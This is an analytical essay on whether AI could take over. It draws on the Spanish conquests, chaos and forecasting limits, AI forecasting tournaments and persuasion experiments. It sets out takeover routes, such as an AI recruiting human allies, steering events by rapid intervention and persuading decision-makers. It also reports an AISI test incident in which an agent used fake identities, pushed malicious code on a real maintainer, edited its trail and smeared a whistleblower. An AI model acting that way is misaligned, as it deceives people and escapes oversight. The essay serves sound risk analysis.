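Many historians now focus on the local armies. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) points out that the Spaniards' allies vastly outnumbered them, and Publishers Weekly's review of the book calls the conquest "in many respects a civil war between natives". According to ICT News, Restall attributes the Aztec defeat to disease, political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel. He has since regretted the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances themselves. On this reading,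 a very large army conquered Mexico, and only 1% of it was Spanish.

Carballo partly explains why the 1% ended up in charge. Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the states they defeated and left their politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans expected something similar when they helped the Spanish. But Spain was building an empire that ruled directly. The Tlaxcalans kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but they had to argue for it.

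Townsend puts technology at the centre, including ships, horses and printing as well as weapons. Metal armour stopped most arrows, and three horsemen could rout the enemy even when the Spaniards were in a dire situation. In the campaign after the retreat from Tenochtitlan, Cortés fought many battles over several weeks before he lost a man. She thinks the Spaniards would have starved or lost to superior numbers without their allies, but that technology kept those allies loyal. Tlaxcala sued for peace after Cortés had burned more than ten of its villages, and its leaders could see that his ships connected him to a distant country with more soldiers.

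Her account explains both the near-disasters and the final result, which makes it more convincing than one based on disease or diplomacy alone. It also weakens Kokotajlo's claim that the Spaniards' technology was "not that much better". A military historian quoted in the Alignment Forum discussion goes further, describing American armies as thousands of years behind Eurasian ones. The decisive items were old ones such as horses, pikes and metal axes, so a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* also criticises Restall for underrating cavalry, which the defenders could not effectively counter. Kokotajlo can fairly reply that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

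The Portuguese case has a similar problem. The same military historian calls Portuguese warships "functionally unbeatable" in the Indian Ocean, and Barnett notes that Albuquerque took ports and left the large inland empires alone.

### What an AI would need

In all of these accounts, the conquerors had local help. Some readers of Understanding AI objected that an AI starts with no allies. Cortés also started with none, but he offered the Tlaxcalans help against an enemy they already had, which required no great gift for persuasion. An AI might do the same for one side in a rivalry between states or companies. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

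Several AIs might compete for such allies. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* suggests that an AI faction would have to choose between waiting to grow stronger and striking before a rival did. A faction with human supporters could strike earlier.

An AI's other needs would depend on which account of the conquests is right. If disease was decisive, the AI would have to cause a disaster of similar size or be lucky enough for one to happen. If technology was decisive, the AI would need a large lead in equipment. That would take time to build, and other AIs might help the defenders match it. Kokotajlo thinks better software for drones, cyberattacks and intelligence work might be enough. The conquests can't show whether it would be, because the Spanish soldiers brought better weapons with them.

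The Spaniards also brought the reputation of a powerful state. Cortés spoke in the king's name, although the king had not authorised his expedition, and the soldiers sent to arrest him joined him instead. An AI acting against its developers would have no such state behind it unless it won one over.

Two victories are also a small sample, and they aren't independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés. Kokotajlo says there weren't many failed attempts, but he also mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado, who had served under Cortés, tried and failed to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. Many of the people he had forced to come with him died in the snow of the Andes, and by the time he arrived, a rival Spaniard had already founded a city in the region.

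The Aztecs lost even though they noticed the threat at once. Kokotajlo was surprised by how good their intelligence on Cortés was from the moment he arrived, but they did not know what cavalry or cannon could do until they had lost battles to them. He contrasts them with Japan in 1853, when an American fleet arrived to force the country to open its ports. Dutch traders had warned the Japanese government, its leader kept well away from the visitors, and Japan modernised without being conquered. Kokotajlo admits that Japan's greater unity may have mattered more than the warning. Still, the contrast suggests that defenders need to understand an attacker's methods as well as know that the attacker exists.

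The conquests took years, and control took much longer. Restall calls the belief that the Spaniards quickly completed the conquest the "myth of completion". John Elliott, quoted in lecture notes from the University of Warwick, judged that Spain had asserted its sovereignty over large areas by 1540, but that this was "more effective in some regions than in others". At first, the Spaniards governed through local lords and collected tribute through the existing system. The Maya, who had no single emperor to capture, held out much longer than the Aztecs. Their last independent kingdom fell in 1697.

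Kokotajlo replies that it is little comfort if invaders take control slowly. He focuses on the last moment when the defenders could still have driven them out, even if the worst consequences come decades later. This fits the definition of takeover as power that humanity cannot take back. In Peru, the last chance came well after Atahualpa's capture, since Manco's rebellion four years later had a real chance of success.

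The Spaniards did not have to solve the problems that the empires had handled in order to conquer them. The Aztecs had built dikes to protect Tenochtitlan from floods. Cortés's men breached one to let their boats through, and the colonial government never got the water under control. In 1629, a century after the conquest, a flood left much of Mexico City under water for about five years.

### Humans and chimpanzees

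Chimpanzees are the usual example of a stronger animal that humans have overtaken. People who expect a superintelligence to prevail think humans did this through individual intelligence, and that a far smarter mind would have a similar advantage over humans.

David Chapman disputes this in *Better without AI*. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that important technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently without any rise in innate intelligence. He underrates prehistoric people, who had fire and stone tools and had reached every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But he is probably right about the industrial revolution, which happened much too fast for brains to have changed.

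In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans became powerful by learning from each other, so that each generation could build on what earlier ones had found out. In tests he cites, two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. He also describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha but did not know how to prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

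Individual intelligence must matter to some extent, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not pick up human culture. A brain may have to pass some threshold before knowledge can accumulate, with accumulated knowledge then accounting for most further gains in ability.

The conquests fit Henrich's account well. Townsend, following the biologist Jared Diamond, traces the Spanish lead in technology to the earlier start of farming in Eurasia, where the wild crops were better. Mesoamericans needed thousands of years to breed maize from a nearly useless grass. The Spaniards had more accumulated knowledge than the Aztecs, but there is no reason to think they were more intelligent. The conquests therefore don't show what an advantage in intelligence can do. Kokotajlo suggests only that greater intelligence would "perhaps" give an AI the same benefits as experience.

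The cultural account, which Chapman uses to cast doubt on the powers of a superintelligence, may give more reason to worry. A language model learns from a large share of what people have written, so it starts with far more of humanity's accumulated knowledge than any one person could learn. Henrich also argues that large, well-connected groups accumulate knowledge faster, and many copies of an AI that shared their discoveries would be such a group. If accumulated knowledge matters more than individual intelligence, AIs might together overpower people without any of them being more intelligent than a capable person.

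However, defenders can use the same written knowledge, and some of what matters was never written down. No book available to Burke and Wills explained how to prepare the fern. To get ahead of humanity as a whole, an AI would have to discover things that nobody knows yet, which in war and politics usually means testing ideas on real people. Cortés had spent fifteen years in the Caribbean before he landed in Mexico.

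## Forecasting societies

Some sceptics argue that societies are so unpredictable that, beyond a certain point, more intelligence brings hardly any more foresight and therefore little strategic advantage. They think a superintelligence would be in much the same position as Cortés, who did not foresee the smallpox epidemic or the uprising that drove him out of Tenochtitlan. Nobody in 1519 could have told him how the war would end. The physics behind this argument is sound, but it limits forecasting much more than action.

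### How errors grow

A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster measures the starting state with an error $e$, then after a time $t$ the error in the forecast is roughly

$$e \exp(\lambda t),$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the system amplifies errors. Once the error reaches some size $E$, the forecast is no better than a simple baseline, such as the average of past years. The time this takes is the prediction horizon:

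$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{E}{e}.$$

Because $e$ is inside the logarithm, better measurement extends the horizon only a little. Errors double every $\ln 2/\lambda$, so dividing the initial error by a million adds $\log_2 10^6$, or about 20, doubling times. If errors double every day, an instrument a million times better gives about 20 more days of useful forecasts, and another 20 days would take another millionfold improvement.

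Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example for the research group AI Impacts. Three round disks of radius $R$ = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of $L$ = 5 cm between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they bounce off in directions that differ by an angle of at least $2d/R$. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least $2Ld/R$ apart, which is five times the original distance. After $N$ bounces, the distance is at least $5^N d$.

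If $d$ is the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, the gap grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. One ball could then hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it entirely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming much more precisely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence can predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces. A player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three, so aiming a million times more precisely adds only about nine bounces.

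*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power. Its main example is the weather, where simulations predict less accurately than historical averages do after about ten days. Physicists have also found systems with a different limit, called undecidability. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), even a being that knew such a system's present state perfectly could not fully work out its future.

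This is much harder to apply to a country, since nobody has measured $\lambda$ for one. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that chaos among neurons amplifies errors within a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain would soon behave differently from the original. But forecasters seldom need that much detail. An insurer can estimate next year's road deaths without knowing who will die. Heninger and Johnson accept that the averages of a chaotic system are often predictable, although in some systems the averages themselves change unpredictably. Societies probably have both kinds of behaviour. Road deaths change slowly from year to year, while a war may start because of one unexpected incident.

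### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

The fullest attempt to base an argument about AI takeover on unpredictability is *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. It distinguishes short-term goals from long-term ones. A short-term goal produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a program or a choice of shares to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years or taking over the world, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out.

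They accept that a powerful AI with long-term goals may one day exist, but doubt that in several key fields only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They argue that takeover requires both, because by then people will have AIs of their own. An AI with long-term goals would therefore face humans aided by AIs with short-term goals, rather than unaided humans.

Their main reason is that intelligence helps less the further ahead one forecasts. A sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple rule by a wide margin when predicting days or weeks ahead, but far enough ahead both do equally badly. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to work on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not impossible to answer.

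Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two ways of running a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve a measurable outcome. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human chief executive would then decide. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen based on an enormous tree of possible moves. The board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think boards are unlikely to do that, and that such strategies would fail anyway because real events are too chaotic.

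They also expect AI that makes long-term plans to be harder to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. If the reward comes only at the end of a long plan, most attempts may fail before reaching it. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of ruining the plan. A 100-step plan then succeeds about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. Nobody can return a company to an earlier state and try again, as a program can with a game.

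Some of this describes the AI of 2022. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and their example of a language model was GPT-3. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models, and METR has found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every few months. Those are mostly software tasks that take a skilled person hours, so AI did master short tasks first, as Barak and Edelman expected. But task length has grown steadily, with no sign of a natural boundary between short-term and long-term work.

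Their view of the contest also assumes that the humans on a human-AI team contribute something. They mention in a footnote that teams of humans and chess engines used to beat engines playing alone, but that nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the humans no longer helped. A human chief executive who approved whatever an AI adviser recommended could become superfluous in the same way.

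A takeover might not need a brilliant ten-year strategy either. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which is short-term work by their definition, and an attacker could gain a lot from a series of successful hacks. They answer that short-term AI would also help defenders build more secure systems. That is plausible, but the outcome would then depend on whether defenders build them in time, which chaos theory can't settle.

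### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman regard politicians and chief executives as the people who make the longest-term decisions. To support their argument, they cite a study by Dal Bó and co-authors that compares Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive test across occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
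| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Doctors score about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, and the heads of the largest firms about 0.85. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. Pay data give their argument some support, since large firms pay their chief executives three times what a doctor earns and could presumably hire people with higher scores if they thought it worthwhile.

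But the table could not have shown an average three standard deviations above the mean. The army's scale runs from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even men who all had the top score would average only two standard deviations above the mean. The scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. Under Barak and Edelman's theory, intelligence should matter less at the top of a large firm, because running one involves more people and probably longer plans.

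The averages describe who gets each job, not how much intelligence helps someone do it. Medical schools select students largely by grades, while boards look for other qualities as well. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma would produce the same pattern, even if intelligence were very useful to a chief executive. It is also doubtful that the occupations differ in the way the argument needs. A commenter on the essay observed that mathematicians may follow a plan for decades, while many companies think about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

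Even a perfect study of this kind would cover only the human range of ability. The data give some reason to doubt that a slightly cleverer chief executive is much better, but they provide almost no evidence about an AI that could read every document in the company each morning.

### Predicting children's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge is a more direct test of whether sophisticated methods beat simple ones. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The data came from a study that followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000 and repeatedly interviewed their families. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They also released six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and asked the researchers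 to predict the same outcomes for the others.

The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (a measure of perseverance), whether the family suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. The organisers scored predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y$ is the true outcome, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average among the families whose outcomes were public. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores about 0.

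The teams submitted 160 valid entries, many of which used machine learning. The best scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An ordinary regression with four predictors did nearly as well. Three described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was usually the same outcome measured at age nine.

That is good evidence for Barak and Edelman's claim that sophisticated methods add little when a system is hard to predict, but it does not show where the limit of prediction lies. The teams worked in 2017 with data on a few thousand families, and the interviewers may never have asked about what mattered most, such as a particular teacher or a parent's illness. More intelligence could not have recovered information missing from the data, but an AI that could choose what to measure might have done better.

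The challenge also set a harder task than many strategists face. The teams had to predict what would happen to every family six years later, whereas a fraudster, for example, needs only a few targets to respond.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasting tournaments test something closer to strategy, since the questions are about elections, prices, wars and laws. A study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters, the best human entrants, could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Differences in human skill therefore still matter for forecasts made most of a year ahead.

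AI systems have caught up quickly. In October 2025, superforecasters still had a clear lead on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5.

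The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. On 5 September, an entrant became the first AI to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

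The forecasting platform Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which neither side can copy the other. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* cover 99 questions from early 2026, answered by ten professional forecasters and by a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. The bots averaged −1.25, which means they gave the actual outcome roughly 99% as much probability as the professionals did. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20, or roughly 82% as much probability. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI could pass its professionals by mid-2027.

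These results do not yet show AI forecasting better than the best people. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although much of their skill comes from discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its ForecastBench comparison becomes less reliable with time and has promised a new human round for autumn 2026.

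Good Judgment also suspects that some AIs mostly copy the market. On many ForecastBench questions, the forecaster sees the current price on a prediction market, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found none that beat the price it was given. The superforecasters had not beaten it either.

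This could mean that both humans and AIs are near the limit of what anyone can know a few months ahead. But a trader with a small advantage can profit without beating the market on every question, by betting only where the price looks wrong. For example, Hindustan Times reports that one developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case, and luck may have played a large part.

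A strategist also needs to forecast what would follow from each of its possible choices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if a certain party wins, than on ordinary ones. Causal questions are harder still, because a party may win as a result of the bad economy that people later blame on it. Researchers at the institute are testing AIs on Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. No one can do that with a country, and nobody has had time to test AI forecasts over many years.

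### Steering without a forecast

The best reply to the argument from chaos starts with an observation in Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up reliable ramps, avoiding the disks where its path is chaotic. A comment on the LessWrong copy argues that Heninger has conceded the point here. Good players keep scoring without knowing where the ball would be after 12 bounces, so the limit on prediction does not limit skill.

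The error formula shows why. Suppose an agent observes the system and corrects it at intervals of $\Delta t$, each time reducing the error to $e$. The error then never exceeds

$$e \exp(\lambda\,\Delta t),$$

however long the process continues. In Heninger's game, a player who could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce would never be more than about half a millimetre off at the next one. A player who could nudge it only after every fourth bounce would be about 6 cm off by then and would lose control.

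Speed therefore helps more than precision here. Measuring twice as precisely halves the largest error, but acting twice as often reduces the growth factor to its square root. The LessWrong commenter treats fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention as substitutes, so an agent with a lot of one can manage with less of the others. Experimental fusion reactors hold a chaotic plasma in place with fast, fairly simple control systems. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which rapid vibration can hold upright.

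The same essay objects that the argument from chaos would also prove that humans can't plan. People can plan, so the question is how much predictable structure remains for a better mind to find. Recent forecasting results don't settle this, because AIs have only just matched the best human forecasters. AI Impacts, despite its emphasis on chaos, also doubts that humans with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. It thinks Barak and Edelman show that the difference in skill may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

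Chaos rules out takeovers in which an AI, however intelligent, plans a whole chain of events in advance from one small action. In AI Impacts' example, an AI's remark slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling factories. To steer events, an AI would have to keep intervening, and every intervention would give people another chance to notice.

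Unlike plasma, people also resist. A government under attack can change its passwords, arrest suspects or act at random to make its next move hard to guess. An AI that acts in seconds would have a large advantage over a committee that meets once a month, but a much smaller one over defenders with their own fast AI systems. Barak and Edelman's case is stronger here than in their argument about chief executives, because defenders can detect and block an intrusion without a long-term strategy.

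An AI can correct its plans quickly only when the results also arrive quickly. An AI manipulating a market could see the effect of each trade within seconds and adjust the next one, but an AI reforming schools would still have to wait years for each result.

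## Persuading people and exploiting rules

A conversation gives feedback almost as quickly as a market does. A chatbot can try an argument on thousands of strangers a day and ask each of them a few minutes later whether they have changed their mind. An AI trying to make an institution serve its ends could practise persuasion on the institution's members, or on people like them. It could also look for gaps in the rules the members follow, without trying to change their opinions. Researchers have tested both approaches, but persuasion much more thoroughly.

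### Persuasion experiments

In most of the experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, or how much they prefer one candidate, on a scale from 0 to 100, then rate it again after a conversation. A control group talks about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. That is roughly four times the average effect of the advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, which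 are a useful baseline because parties spend so much on advertising. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025, but one of the researchers told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect". Participants knew that the bot would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether a real campaign would get the same result, as Nature Asia (2025) notes.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study of what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. So persuasiveness doesn't simply rise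 with a model's general ability, at least among the models of 2025.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which neither of the two studies above did. Its four experiments involved 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, usually for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

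| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

To coach the debaters, the researchers let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

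The fourth experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The result is impressive, but giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much smaller decision than changing a vote or approving a loan.

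### Why the AI won

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's replies as short and slow as the debaters', the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters.

The unrestricted AI's extra words carried more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Across all the groups of humans and AIs in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

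Accuracy also suffered in the *Science* study, where the methods that made models more persuasive consistently made them less truthful. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not "more compelling than truth". A model pushed to keep producing claims may run out of accurate ones.

If volume explains the AI's advantage, that advantage may depend on the medium. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, at 294 words a reply, while a coached debater typed fewer than 300 words. A person speaking at 150 words a minute could say 2,100 words in 14 minutes, so speech would remove much of the human's disadvantage, although few people could recall 37 relevant facts without notes.

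Some of Understanding AI's readers argued that persuasion works best face to face and between people who trust each other. The experiments didn't test the effect of trust, because everyone in them was talking to a stranger. As for meeting face to face, Hackenburg and colleagues mention recent research in which political messages worked only slightly better as video than as text. Nobody has yet compared an AI with a good negotiator who is in the same room as the person they both want to convince.

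### From an opinion to an election result

For a shift in opinion measured on a rating scale to change an institution, a campaign must reach people and hold their attention, and the effect must last until they vote or decide. Rivals may also be using the same tools on the same people.

In these experiments, most of the effect faded within months. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of it remained after more than a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months.

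Suppose a campaign uses AI conversations to win a referendum with a million voters. The table follows the measured effect through each step. Most of the other numbers are guesses, and they affect the answer more than the measured ones do.

| Step | Figure | Measured or assumed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electorate | 1,000,000 people, all of whom vote | Assumed | 1,000,000 voters |
| Reach | The campaign contacts 20% | Assumed | 200,000 people |
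| Attention | 10% of those hold a full conversation | Assumed | 20,000 people |
| Immediate effect | 12.9 points | Measured | Still 20,000 people |
| Votes | Each point switches one vote per 100 people | Assumed | 2,580 switched votes |
| Ten months' delay | The effect falls to 1.9 points | Measured | 380 switched votes |
| Rivals | They cancel half the effect | Assumed | 190 switched votes |

Each switched vote takes one from one side and gives it to the other, so 190 switches change the margin by 380 votes, or about 0.04% of the total. Timing matters much more than eloquence here. If the campaign held its conversations just before polling day and the other assumptions stayed the same, it would change the margin by 2,580 votes, or about a quarter of a percentage point.

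Small effects sometimes decide elections. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. In an electorate of that size, even the early campaign in the table would have changed the margin by about 2,280 votes. But a campaign can't choose how close an election will be, and it usually doesn't know ten months ahead which ones will be close.

The company that runs a popular chatbot has a much easier task because it already has an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If the company's chatbot argued for one side with half the electorate, the lasting effect was again 1.9 points and no rival responded, it would switch 9,500 votes in every million and move the margin by 1.9 percentage points. Such a campaign would be hard to hide, because half the electorate would have the conversations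 on their phones.

People with equal access to the same AI could still be vulnerable to its supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. They also suggest that persuasive AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Both could happen at once, leaving more groups able to campaign but all of them dependent on the same few companies.

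### Whether persuasion has a low ceiling

Sceptics think persuasion can't be improved much. People already have opinions and pay little attention to politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 experiments in which political advertisements had small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. Messages also differ far more in how often people see them than in how persuasive they are. On this view, even a superintelligence would have little success persuading such inattentive voters.

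The 2026 results contradict part of the sceptics' case. The AI's effect was more than 50% larger than that of world-class debaters, so those debaters are not at the limit of what a short text conversation can do. But much of the sceptics' case is about lasting change, and good evidence supports that part, since six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared after ten months. The participants also had a financial incentive to read what the AI wrote, and few voters would spend 14 minutes reading its arguments about policy without being paid.

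The limit on AI persuasion could still be higher than these experiments suggest. Every participant had only a short exchange with a model, and no one knows whether the effects would add up for someone who talked to the same assistant every day for years. The models were also well below superintelligence, so the results can't show how persuasive a much stronger model could be.

An AI might also do better to target the few people who make a decision instead of the electorate. It would then not need to reach large numbers of people, though a minister or judge is harder to convince than a paid volunteer, because they hear from the other side and have staff who can check what they are told. That protection is much weaker if the staff use the same AI to check.

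### One maintainer and several fake identities

In July 2026, an AI tried to influence one such decision-maker, the maintainer of an open-source software project. An open-source project is a small institution that publishes its code and lets anyone propose changes, but a maintainer decides which ones to accept.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

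In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to SC Media (2026), it also used another false account to discredit a 24-year-old who had warned the maintainer about the code. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

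The agent was trying to complete its assigned task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI has not established when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and a few events under these conditions are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

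Still, the failure illustrates that institutions are harder to manipulate when they test what people submit than when they rely on who is asking. In the persuasion experiments, participants had only the AI's word for its claims and rarely noticed the false ones. Here, a maintainer could read the code, and a suspicious outsider opened it safely on an isolated system, so inventing supporters was not enough for the agent to succeed.

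AISI was less reassured, because in several cases only human vigilance prevented success. An attacker can also keep trying, and a warning about one attempt protects other maintainers only if they receive it before the next attempt. That month's intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face targeted computer systems rather than a person's judgement.

### Loopholes as bugs

Manipulation does not always require deception. The security technologist Bruce Schneier uses the word "hack" for a move that follows a system's rules but defeats their purpose. Gerrymandering is one example, and voting for a second choice to keep out a third is arguably another. His *Hacking the Tax Code* compares tax law to a computer program that calculates the tax owed from a year's financial information. Loopholes are the program's bugs, and thousands of tax lawyers and accountants already make a living looking for them.

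Schneier worries about AI finding loopholes. Software companies can fix a bug within days, but a legislature may take years to close a loophole, so if AI finds them much faster than people do, more will be open at any time. In *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, Schneier (2023) imagines hundreds or thousands of new tax loopholes, some using the laws of several countries at once. He also expects AI to draft "micro-legislation", tiny provisions that benefit one group without appearing to.

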